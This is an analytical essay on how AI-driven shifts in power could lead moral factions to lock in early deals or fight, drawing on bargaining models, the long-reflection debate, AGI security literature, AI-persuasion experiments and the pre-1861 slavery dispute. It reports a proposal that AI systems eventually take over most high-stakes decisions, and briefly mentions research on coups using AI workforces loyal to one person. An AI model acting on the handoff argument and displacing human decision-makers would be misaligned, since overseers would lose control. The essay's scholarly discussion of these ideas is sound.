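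A winner's temptation to break the deal depends on the same attitude to risk that made the deal attractive. With logarithmic utility, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 raises the winner's utility only from 3.7 to 4, so an 8 percent chance of failing and being left with 1 unit would deter it from trying. A faction that values every unit equally would try unless the chance of failure was about 50 percent or higher. So the factions that gain most from insurance are also the easiest to hold to their promises, and a moral faction with an unlimited desire for resources is a poor partner for both reasons. A winner with a decisive advantage may face no risk of failure, in which case even a small gain would be enough for it to break the deal.

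Insurance companies pay out partly because courts would make them. Factions in one country can use courts too, but Forethought notes that judges in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If a government later gave every citizen a claim to some distant star, a deal signed today might not cover it. Present wealth held in escrow would be too small to secure such a deal instead.

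### The case for waiting

Terms settled early may also be terms that nobody should want. In a 2018 interview, summarised in *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird 2020), MacAskill argued that earlier societies treated as common sense many things that now seem horrifying, and that people today are very probably making similar mistakes. He suggested that it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before humanity spreads to the stars and takes its mistakes along. The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, took up the idea in its research agenda. The agenda, also reproduced in Aird (2020), describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it takes any irreversible step of immense importance.

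MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, still thinks that committing now to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake. He prefers to aim for "viatopia", his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome without yet knowing what that is. A long reflection would be one form of it. EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions the objection that humanity's long-term strategy may not divide into separate stages, and lists economist Robin Hanson's 2021 post "'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea".

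Delay in itself may do little harm. In the discussion of his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano estimates that putting off space settlement would lose about a billionth of its value per year. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000. If he is even roughly right, the serious objections to waiting are about what happens to power in the meantime.

AI could make the time more productive. According to Forethought's 2025 essay, much moral disagreement may come from disagreement about facts, or from reasoning errors that people would admit once shown them, and AI systems seem well suited to finding both. The ecologists and the welfarists disagree partly about how much small wild animals suffer. If they signed a treaty today and research later showed that insects feel nothing, they might have committed a large part of the galaxy to preventing suffering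 that would never have occurred.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The piece argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people and fast enough to keep up with events. Asking them for advice wouldn't be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. The systems would have to be willing to change their values in response to arguments, and people would test them on smaller decisions first.

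Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct view, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. These guesses rest on philosophical argument, and no evidence could really confirm them. But anyone who accepts even part of the gap between compromise and the correct view will think that terms settled early, which can only be a compromise between present views, give up a great deal of value.

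Forethought is less confident that reflection would bring people together, since people who start with similar views may end up far apart. For example, two people who became utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences were best and what kinds of minds should have them. The factions might correct their factual mistakes but end deliberation further apart than they began, and they would then have to bargain under a different balance of power.

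The commenter Wei Dai guessed that people will lose more than half of all potential value by deliberating badly. He worried that competition may have kept societies from drifting into bad habits of thought so far, and that without it they may drift and never recover. Christiano put the loss at about 20 percent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. He thought this half came mainly from people's ability to lock in a bad view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Such restrictions could also rule out some of the early deals that Forethought favours.

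### How deliberation moves power

Power shifts during deliberation even if nobody changes their mind. Forethought notes that people with patient, altruistic views are likely to save more, and might also have more children for the sake of the future. Suppose two factions start with equal wealth. One reinvests enough for its wealth to grow by 5 percent a year, while the other spends more on its present projects and its wealth grows by 3 percent. After a century, which is very short compared with the long reflection, the first faction owns 87 percent of their combined wealth.

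Deliberation also changes minds, and converts bring their votes, money and work with them. Supporters of deliberation want minds to change, but a faction that loses members also loses power. Someone has to choose the AI advisers, frame the questions and decide when to stop, and these choices can influence who gains. Christiano adds that persuasion often can't be classed as either deliberation or competition. People need to hear each other's arguments to learn, and the same conversations let them manipulate one another.

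Suppose the ecologists would win a fight today with probability 0.7, and that forcing their terms through is worth 0.65 to them. If both factions deliberate instead, the faction whose view prevails gets 0.8 of the future and the other gets 0.2. The ecologists' expected share from deliberating depends on how sure they are of their own view and how much they trust the process.

| Ecologists' confidence that they are right | Chance they give the process of finding the right answer | Chance that their view prevails | Their expected share if they wait |
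|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30% | 34% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.50 |

In the top row, the ecologists' view prevails if they are right and the process works, or if they are wrong and it fails. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so their expected share is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69. These ecologists expect to gain by waiting. If they are just as sure of their view but think the process is no better than a coin toss, or that somebody has rigged it against them, they do better by forcing their terms through now. The welfarists could later concede another 0.05 to avoid a fight, but this wouldn't be enough to persuade them to wait.

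A faction's present strength also affects whether it will agree to deliberate. The welfarists can expect only 0.25 from a fight today, so they would agree even if they thought their view had only a one in ten chance of prevailing. Factions that favor open-ended reflection will therefore tend to be weak now and confident in their views, and a strong faction may reasonably wonder about their motives.

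The ecologists in the bottom row doubt their own view and trust the deliberation process, but they too expect a smaller share if they wait. Whether they wait depends on what they ultimately want. If they want wild ecosystems to survive whatever anyone discovers later, they force their terms through, because they expect a share of 0.65 that way and 0.50 if they wait. If they want the right view to govern the future, whichever view that is, they should wait. Waiting gives the right view 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the future's resources on average. Forcing their terms through gives it 0.45, because they think their own terms are as likely to be wrong as right.

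A faction that doubts its values has reason to wait for deliberation only if it is also willing to give them up if they turn out to be mistaken. Forethought suspects that most people are not. They may accept only reflection that can't depart from some starting belief, such as environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Forethought compares this to someone who buys their partner a birthday present despite strongly suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on something else.

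Bentham's Bulldog replies that if people would want something after careful reflection, they have a reason to pursue it now, just as a person about to drink poison has a reason to put the glass down even without knowing what is in it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks of reflection as learning facts, but it is less likely to persuade an ecologist who thinks of it as gradually becoming someone with other loyalties. The same essay gives the neglect of wild animals' suffering as a leading example of a moral error people may be making, one that reflective AI systems might correct. Ecologists who read it will notice that an advocate of the process already has some hope that it will favor the welfarists' view.

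Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing decisions to AI systems only if systems from several developers agree on a plan, to reduce the danger that somebody builds them to serve narrow interests. This could reassure the ecologists if people they trusted had built one of the systems. But if the systems inherited their makers' disagreements, they might never agree on anything important, and in practice whoever was strongest would decide.

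Rival factions might also hand over decisions because each expects the AI systems to confirm its views. If the welfarists are as confident as the ecologists in the top row, each side expects 0.69 of the future, or 1.38 between them. Both may therefore sign, but at least one has misjudged its prospects and will probably find out before the deliberation is over. Suppose the advisers begin to favour the welfarists in the fifth year. Deliberation, which was supposed to come before the shift in power, would then have caused that shift itself. The ecologists' expected share would start to fall towards 0.2 while they still had most of their present strength, giving them a reason to break off and force their terms through.

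### The promise that waiting requires

Two factions that agree to deliberate for thirty years are also promising how they will behave in the meantime. If one gains a decisive advantage in the tenth year, it can say it has deliberated enough. It might even believe this, since a faction that has just won will probably find its own arguments convincing.

The promise has to be very reliable. Even the ecologists who trust the process expect only 0.69 from waiting, against 0.65 from forcing their terms through. They would refuse to wait if they saw more than about a 6 percent chance that the welfarists would take everything before the reflection ended. At 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk would pass 6 percent in the seventh year. For a reflection of 10,000 years, the risk would have to stay below roughly one in 160,000 a year, and no human institution has come close to that reliability.

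*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes one piece of such a promise, an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without wide approval. A launch is a distinct act that others might detect, so this may be among the easier promises to check. It would also protect most of what is at stake in the long term. But a faction could keep the agreement and still gain enough computing power or influence on Earth to dictate terms once it ended.

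Freezing the whole balance of power would close that gap. Christiano considers pausing competition while people work out what they want, but calls this a tall order because they would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He prefers to separate competition from deliberation. AI systems would earn money and protect people while the people deliberated at their own pace, and the people would later tell the systems how to use the gains.

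This would keep the pressure to win from distorting what people believe, provided the AI systems were loyal and competent. But a faction could still lose power. If the welfarists' systems outgrew the ecologists', the ecologists might reach excellent conclusions and be unable to act on them. Christiano's best guess, which he doesn't consider very likely, is that quick agreements would protect some people from falling far behind, and that those people would go on deliberating for years or decades. In that case, people could postpone the moral questions only if they settled some questions about power early.

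### Settling some terms and leaving others open

Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only who owns future resources and leave their use open. The ecologists and the welfarists might each get half, then take as long as they liked to decide how to use it. This would provide the insurance without locking in anyone's moral mistakes. It works less well if each side cares about what happens in the other's half, as the welfarists do.

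A smaller guarantee would keep much of the benefit. Forethought mentions a rule that nobody may commit more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual resources in early deals. In its example of the two powers, suppose the winner of the 10,000 units has to give the loser a tenth. Each power then has an equal chance of ending up with 9,000 units or 1,000, which is worth as much to it as a certain 3,000. The original gamble is worth 100 and an even split 5,000. The winner also has less reason to cheat, since a little over a 1 percent chance of losing everything would deter it, compared with 8 percent under an even split.

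However, a small guarantee does little to stop a declining faction from acting early. Ecologists who could get 0.65 of the future by acting now won't wait in exchange for a promise of 0.1. Partial terms are therefore a good way to handle uncertainty about who will win, but a poor way to restrain a faction whose decline everyone can foresee.

The factions could also make their terms depend on what deliberation finds. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben will each own 50 units whether or not a certain moral theory turns out to be correct. There is a 10 percent chance that it does, in which case Ava thinks each unit can do a hundred times as much good. Ben values a unit the same either way. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good that Ava expects to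 do nearly doubles. Similarly, the welfarists might take control of more habitats if insects turned out to suffer, and fewer if they didn't.

The two sides have to make such a deal before they know the answer, but the deal still makes use of deliberation. It needs a judge whom both sides accept. Forethought suggests a future AI model from a developer that both roughly trust, answering a question whose wording they have agreed on in advance. Both sides would then have reason to fight over the choice of model and wording, and the side that lost the bet would have a strong reason to question the verdict.

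Forethought also considers ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A right to cancel would help people who had similarly signed away a galaxy. But a faction that had since become dominant could escape its obligations by persuading a judge that it had misunderstood what it was giving up.

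A time limit avoids arguments about who made a mistake, since the terms just end. But a short treaty encourages a race before the renewal and offers a declining faction almost nothing. If the stake lasts for billions of years, a twenty-year treaty protects a tiny fraction of it, and the ecologists would have to negotiate the rest after losing their power.

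## Whether AI will shift power enough for the problem to arise

Most of the examples so far assume that the ecologists are about to lose much of their power and that everyone knows it, but either assumption could be wrong. AI might barely change the balance of power between moral factions, or change it only temporarily or in ways nobody can predict. The ecologists would then have no good reason to act early.

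The shift also has to be large compared with the cost of fighting. When almost all the value lies in the future and the combined cost is 0.10, as before, a fall in the ecologists' chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 is large enough.

But the ecologists have to anticipate the fall. Suppose they think the fall to 0.5 will happen with probability q, and that otherwise nothing will change. Their expected fall is then 0.2q, which exceeds the combined cost of 0.10 only if q is above 50 percent. If they feared a fall to 0.2 instead, a probability above 20 percent would be enough.

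A shift in power that soon reverses matters much less when the far future is at stake, unless the faction that is briefly ahead can make its lead permanent. Suppose the welfarists will be ahead for only a year, but have a probability x of using that year to lock in terms that leave the ecologists with nothing. Waiting is then worth at most 0.75(1 − x) to the ecologists, and they fight if x is above about 13 percent. Evidence that leads in AI don't last is therefore reassuring only if the leads are also too short for anyone to lock anything in.

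### What nuclear weapons prevent

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let one nuclear power conquer another. AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion. They would do so even if the American economy became many times larger.

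To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. Fearon can't see how even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A perfect missile shield might lead the rival to deliver its bombs another way, perhaps along drug smuggling routes.

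Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can therefore resist a stronger one.

In the model, this means that war would still do heavy damage to both sides even after one has pulled ahead. Suppose the damage to each side would equal 0.3 of the stake instead of 0.05. A state's chance of winning would then have to fall by more than 0.6 to cause a war, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.2 would not cause one. This assumes that leaders don't count the resources of a galaxy as part of the stake, since the loss of their cities would then be a much smaller fraction of it.

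Fearon also objects to debates that assume AI could have any ability the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against all such abilities. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer that a threat can be real even if it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They may be right, but a government that can't describe the ability it fears will struggle to judge whether its odds are about to fall by 0.1 or by 0.6.

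In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the first country with AGI to gain less than people imagine in conventional war too. In his account, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have left the attacking army surrounded. A perfect intelligence might have identified the best gamble available, but it could not have removed the risk. In Ukraine, each side's advances in drones have led the other to develop jamming or put up nets. Despite its military strength, the United States failed to impose the kind of government it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely, provided that policymakers agree with his assessment.

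### Whether states would attack to stop a rival

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly when a state might go to war over AGI. Their framework has four main variables (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*): the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect these to come quickly and to last.

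Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The simple model doesn't predict the second one. A leader whose chance of winning will fall from 0.9 to 0.6 when others catch up loses as much as a laggard whose chance will fall from 0.4 to 0.1. But the leader already knows what its AI can do and may be able to use it to attack with few losses, while the laggard would be risking war over a technology that nobody has built yet. The same could be true of moral factions. If the ecologists controlled the only advanced AI and expected the welfarists to have their own in two years, the ecologists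 would be the declining faction, even though they were much stronger at the time.

Other writers think rivals would act before anyone had a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat is supposed to deter the bid, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. Patell and Guest place these three at the high extreme among writers who have assessed how likely preventive conflict is.

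Mazarr doesn't find the threat credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) nevertheless finds that sabotage is the likely outcome. His first model is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, while adding dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, can make cooperation possible. Since mutual sabotage is built into a prisoner's dilemma, the first result mostly reflects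 Root's assumption that sabotage is advantageous, which Mazarr disputes.

Rendall and his co-authors are less sure than either camp. They find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take such a risk again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

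Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the facts. A government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He would like the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do, but notes that companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate because it attracts investment. China might not want to attack, however. It could let the Americans develop AGI first, then copy the technology and try to make better use of it.

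Mueller's remedies include making AI infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put this kind of resilience ahead of winning the race to AGI. It attributes much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

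In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps instead thinks that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because states would understand each other's progress. That understanding would help if the danger were miscalculation, but it could make a commitment problem worse. If the ecologists saw a 40 percent chance of a fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and better information raised their estimate to 90 percent, they would have a reason to fight that they didn't have before.

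### Whether an early lead would grow or fade

A country might also gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of global output. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if AGI makes growth speed up as an economy expands, the largest economy pulls further ahead.

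To see how quickly this could happen, suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and each country's annual growth rate is always 5 percent times its output. The leader then starts by growing at 10 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent.

| Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
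| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

The leader needs nine years to reach 92 percent and less than one more to reach 99. A follower that looked only at the first five years might easily conclude that it had nothing to fear. No real economy could keep accelerating like this, since the formula gives infinite output in the tenth year, so the outcome depends heavily on when the acceleration stops. In the example, the follower also gains nothing from the leader's inventions.

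Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this, although that possibility matters most for a commitment problem.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the economist Tobias Sytsma models two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data for improving the AI and profits for buying more chips. The follower can narrow the gap by copying the leader and investing. Roughly, if the feedback from wider use widens the gap by 10 percent a year and imitation closes it by 15 percent, the gap halves in about fourteen years. If the rates are swapped, it doubles in about the same time.

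Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both patterns, including cases in which a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. Rapidly self-improving AI was enough to cause this, but reinvested profits could also do so, more slowly. He also found that the follower gains much more by acting early than by waiting until the gap is wide. Sytsma has policies such as investment in mind, but a declining side considering sabotage could draw the same lesson. His model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, and he describes the results as conditional on both.

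It is hard to tell from the available evidence which pattern the world is in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at roughly the same time. They cite China's rapid progress despite American export controls, and models such as DeepSeek's that compete well with Western ones on key tests. Similar test scores show that imitation is working, at least for models that outsiders can examine, but they don't show how many copies of a model each side can run, which depends on chips.

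How often the lead changes between AI developers is also weak evidence about whether power will shift between moral factions. If the leading developers all had much the same moral outlook, the lead could change every month without affecting the ecologists. A single developer staying ahead for years would shift power between factions only if that developer or its owners favoured one of them.

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is suggestive. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the survey only collected opinions, and coding agents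 that every developer can use may speed them all up without widening any gap between them. Sytsma suggests watching how fast each side's use of AI grows, how heavily it invests in hardware and how much its models improve through use. These figures would be more informative than knowing who is currently ahead.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about fourteen minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had only chatted with an AI system about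 something non-political.

In this experiment, AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the strongest human group, 56 elite debaters who included four world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. They had helped to choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament moved opinion by 7.2 points, and ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7.

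Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI for two four-hour sessions, using a tool that also showed them what it would have written in their place. The practice reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, about 51 words every 92 seconds. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly. Its advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

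These strong results make it hard to dismiss persuasion as a route to power. But moving someone 13 points on a policy question falls short of converting them to a moral view. The participants had agreed to sit through a conversation, and nobody argued the other side. If the ecologists and the welfarists had equally good AI systems, much of the effect might cancel out. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, as most committed members of a faction probably do.

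The number of voters AI can talk to may matter more than how persuasive it is. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 percent of those who talked to a person. Suppose 45 percent of voters support the welfarists, and that such conversions last. If volunteers talk to a tenth of the opponents and convert 30 percent of them, the welfarists' support rises to 46.7 percent. If AI talks to the same number and converts 48 percent, support rises to 47.6 percent. But if AI can talk to half of the opponents, support rises to 58 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasiveness carefully, but an experiment with paid participants can't show how many voters would choose to have such a conversation.

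Fearon and Weisiger both expect AI propaganda to produce more suspicion than agreement. Fearon thinks it would mostly deepen existing divisions, and finds it fanciful that AI could get a huge majority to agree on whatever its owner wants. Weisiger adds that people may resist a message harder if they suspect it is enemy propaganda. Both wrote before these experiments, which are evidence against a general claim that people won't listen to AI. But public trust could still fall once everyone knew that rival factions were using AI.

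### Factions inside one country

Much of the sceptics' case rests on nuclear weapons, which don't protect one faction from another in the same country. Ecologists can't threaten a city they share with the welfarists. A faction can also force its terms through without losing much, for example by rewriting a company's charter. If each side lost 0.01 of the stake this way, a faction would have enough reason to act if it expected its chance of getting its way to fall by just over 0.02.

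The sceptics' other arguments apply better. Fearon stresses that making a brilliant idea work takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things, and that AI can't remove their disagreements. A faction that tried to take over an institution would face the same difficulty, at least while people still staffed it.

Domestic institutions offer another kind of protection. Suppose the courts guarantee each faction 0.4 of the disputed resources whoever is in power, leaving only 0.2 to contest. If the ecologists' chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2, they lose 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is no more than the combined cost of fighting when each side's cost is 0.05. In general, guaranteeing each side a share g multiplies the effect of any shift by 1 − 2g. Elections also help, because a defeat is rarely permanent.

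Many people also belong to several groups. An ecologist who shares a party, a church or a trade union with welfarists would probably see some value in a welfarist victory. If each faction valued the other's victory at 0.4 of its own, a fall of 0.5 in the ecologists' chance of winning would lower their expected payoff by only 0.3. This is still more than 0.10, so in this example overlapping membership would reduce the incentive to fight but not remove it.

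However, these protections can fail in a way that nuclear deterrence doesn't, because they do little to stop a faction that controls the AI systems enforcing the law. Fearon cites research by Davidson and two colleagues on coups in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. He adds that if AI did bring godlike powers, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Domestic institutions therefore reduce the effect of small and moderate shifts in power, but may fail in an extreme one, when a faction most needs them.

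Factions would also find it harder than states to see a shift coming. They have no satellites or spies, and may not know what values a company is training into its AI systems. This should make them slower to act on a real decline. They might also act on an imaginary one, because a movement's leaders can raise money by warning that it is about to lose everything, and its members could not easily check.

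## Whether groups that are losing power fight or entrench their terms

How groups responded to losing power before AI can be used to check the models. The conflict over slavery in the United States before 1861 is an obvious first case because it was partly a moral dispute. The antislavery Republicans come close to being a moral faction. The slaveholders fit the definition less well because they were also defending their enormous wealth in enslaved people, who had no say in any of the bargains.

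### The balance in the Senate

In the unfinished book manuscript *Institutions and Political Commitment*, Weingast (2002) argues that the slaveholding South stayed in the Union because it could block national laws against slavery. The Constitution protected slavery in several ways, such as counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, but Weingast thinks these provisions would not have stopped a determined antislavery majority. He argues that the real protection was an informal rule that there should be as many slave states as free states. Every state has two senators, so equal numbers gave each side a veto. Each side had eight states by 1796, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850.

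Under this arrangement the South didn't have to trust the North, because Southern votes alone could defeat a hostile bill. Most Northern politicians saw little point in attacking slavery when they were bound to fail.

The rule broke down in the 1850s. Mass immigration made the North grow faster than the South. The cotton boom had also raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the West, which made it hard to find new slave states to pair with free ones. Democratic leaders tried and failed to admit Kansas as a slave state. By early 1861, the 19 free states were entitled to 38 senators and the 15 slave states to 30.

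Lincoln opposed the spread of slavery but promised to leave it alone where it existed. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded anyway, and many historians have wondered what the slaveholders were afraid of. Weingast answers that Lincoln was asking them to give up their veto and rely on his promise instead. He may well have meant to keep it, but he couldn't bind the next president.

The account explains why secession followed an election that the South had lost, but not as well why it came when it did. The North's faster growth had been visible since the late 1840s. If slaveholders could see where it would lead, the two-period model suggests that they should have left sooner, while their odds were better. Krainin's result that a shift in power can lead to war after a delay would explain the wait, as would the fact that the veto held until the 1850s. But if the theory fits an early secession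 as well as a late one, the timing gives it little support.

### Why a permanent guarantee failed

In the winter of 1860–61 Congress tried to replace the lost veto with a written promise. The Corwin Amendment would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*, the House passed it on 28 February 1861 by 133 votes to 65, and the Senate on 2 March by 24 to 12. Passage required two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so one changed vote in the Senate would have defeated it.

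Many Republicans hated the Corwin Amendment. Two congressmen called it a "constitutional decree of perpetual bondage", according to the historian Daniel Crofts in TCNJ's *Dan Crofts, Professor Emeritus of History, Talks Civil War and Compromise* (2017). Crofts credits Lincoln with pushing it through when he arrived in Washington in late February. In his inaugural address, Lincoln said he had "no objection" to its being made "express and irrevocable" (Ohio Civil War Central, *Corwin Amendment*).

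The amendment then needed ratification by 26 of the 34 states. Sources disagree about how many did. The Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017) counts six by early 1862, while Ohio Civil War Central counts only the legislatures of Ohio and Maryland, plus a convention in Illinois that didn't follow the required procedure. None of the seceding states ratified it.

The commitment account can explain why the Corwin Amendment failed, even though it offered a permanent constitutional rule to slaveholders who may have feared Lincoln's successors. Under that account, a promise is different from the power to enforce it. The amendment added little to the protection slaveholders already had. Three-quarters of the states have to ratify any constitutional amendment, so fifteen slave states acting together could have blocked abolition by amendment until the Union had 60 states. But they had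 lost the power to block ordinary laws and appointments, and the Corwin Amendment didn't restore it. Congress could still have acted against slavery outside the states, and presidents could still have appointed hostile judges.

Simpler explanations also fit. The offer may have come too late, since seven states had already seceded and, according to ContextUS's *Corwin Amendment (1861)*, refused to consider it. The Gettysburg Compiler blames the speed of the secession movement and adds that Southern moderates failed to see how serious it was.

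Another explanation is that Corwin's offer addressed the wrong issue, because it left out the territories. An earlier plan, the Crittenden Compromise, would have extended an old dividing line to the Pacific and protected slavery in all the territory south of it. The Senate rejected that plan on 16 January by 25 votes to 23, with Republicans casting every no vote. Farrell Evans, in a History.com article, cites the view that the party existed to contain slavery and could not give that up. Civil War News' *Abraham Lincoln, Emancipation, and the Corwin Amendment* describes the amendment as an effort to prevent further secession, particularly by the Border States between North and South.

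The dispute over territories is hard to separate from the commitment problem, because territories become states with senators. Slaveholders who wanted their veto back therefore had reason to insist on the territories. Jefferson Davis and Robert Toombs, two Southern members of the Senate committee that considered the Crittenden plan, voted against it because they thought united Republican opposition made it worthless. That reason fits a worry about whether the promise was credible, but people who had already decided to leave could also have used it as an excuse. If Weingast is right that slavery was unprofitable in the West, the territories might have yielded few slave states anyway. Southern leaders may have wanted something else, such as an admission that slavery was legitimate.

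The amendment may have helped as an offer to keep the Border States in the Union. Four slave states stayed, including Maryland. But Maryland's legislature ratified the amendment only in January 1862, nine months into the war, so its vote is weak evidence of why the state had stayed.

Nobody offered the slave states a restored veto that had both parties' support, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have kept the peace. The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers. It also led to the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865, which abolished slavery. Corwin's amendment, if ratified, would have protected slavery instead. A bargain that left all the negotiating sides better off would have harmed roughly four million enslaved people.

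### Moving decisions out of voters' reach

A group that expects to lose elections can try to transfer decisions to people who aren't elected. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (Hirschl, 2004) argues that this is often why countries adopt bills of rights and let judges strike down laws. In this explanation, which Hirschl calls "hegemonic preservation", political elites who fear losing elections join with business leaders who want protection from regulation and judges who want more influence. The strategy is most likely to succeed if the public trusts the courts, the elites control judicial appointments, and the judges share the elites' outlook.

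The thesis rests largely on reforms in Canada (1982), New Zealand (1990), Israel (1992) and South Africa (1993), which Hirschl compared in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization*. Israel comes closest to a conflict between moral factions. The reform's supporters came from the two largest parties, Likud and Labour, and from the left-wing Meretz, so ordinary party rivalry can't explain it. Hirschl thinks they shared a secular outlook that was losing ground in elected bodies. He also discusses Mexico, where the ruling party greatly strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994, apparently to preserve its influence there, and lost the presidency six years later.

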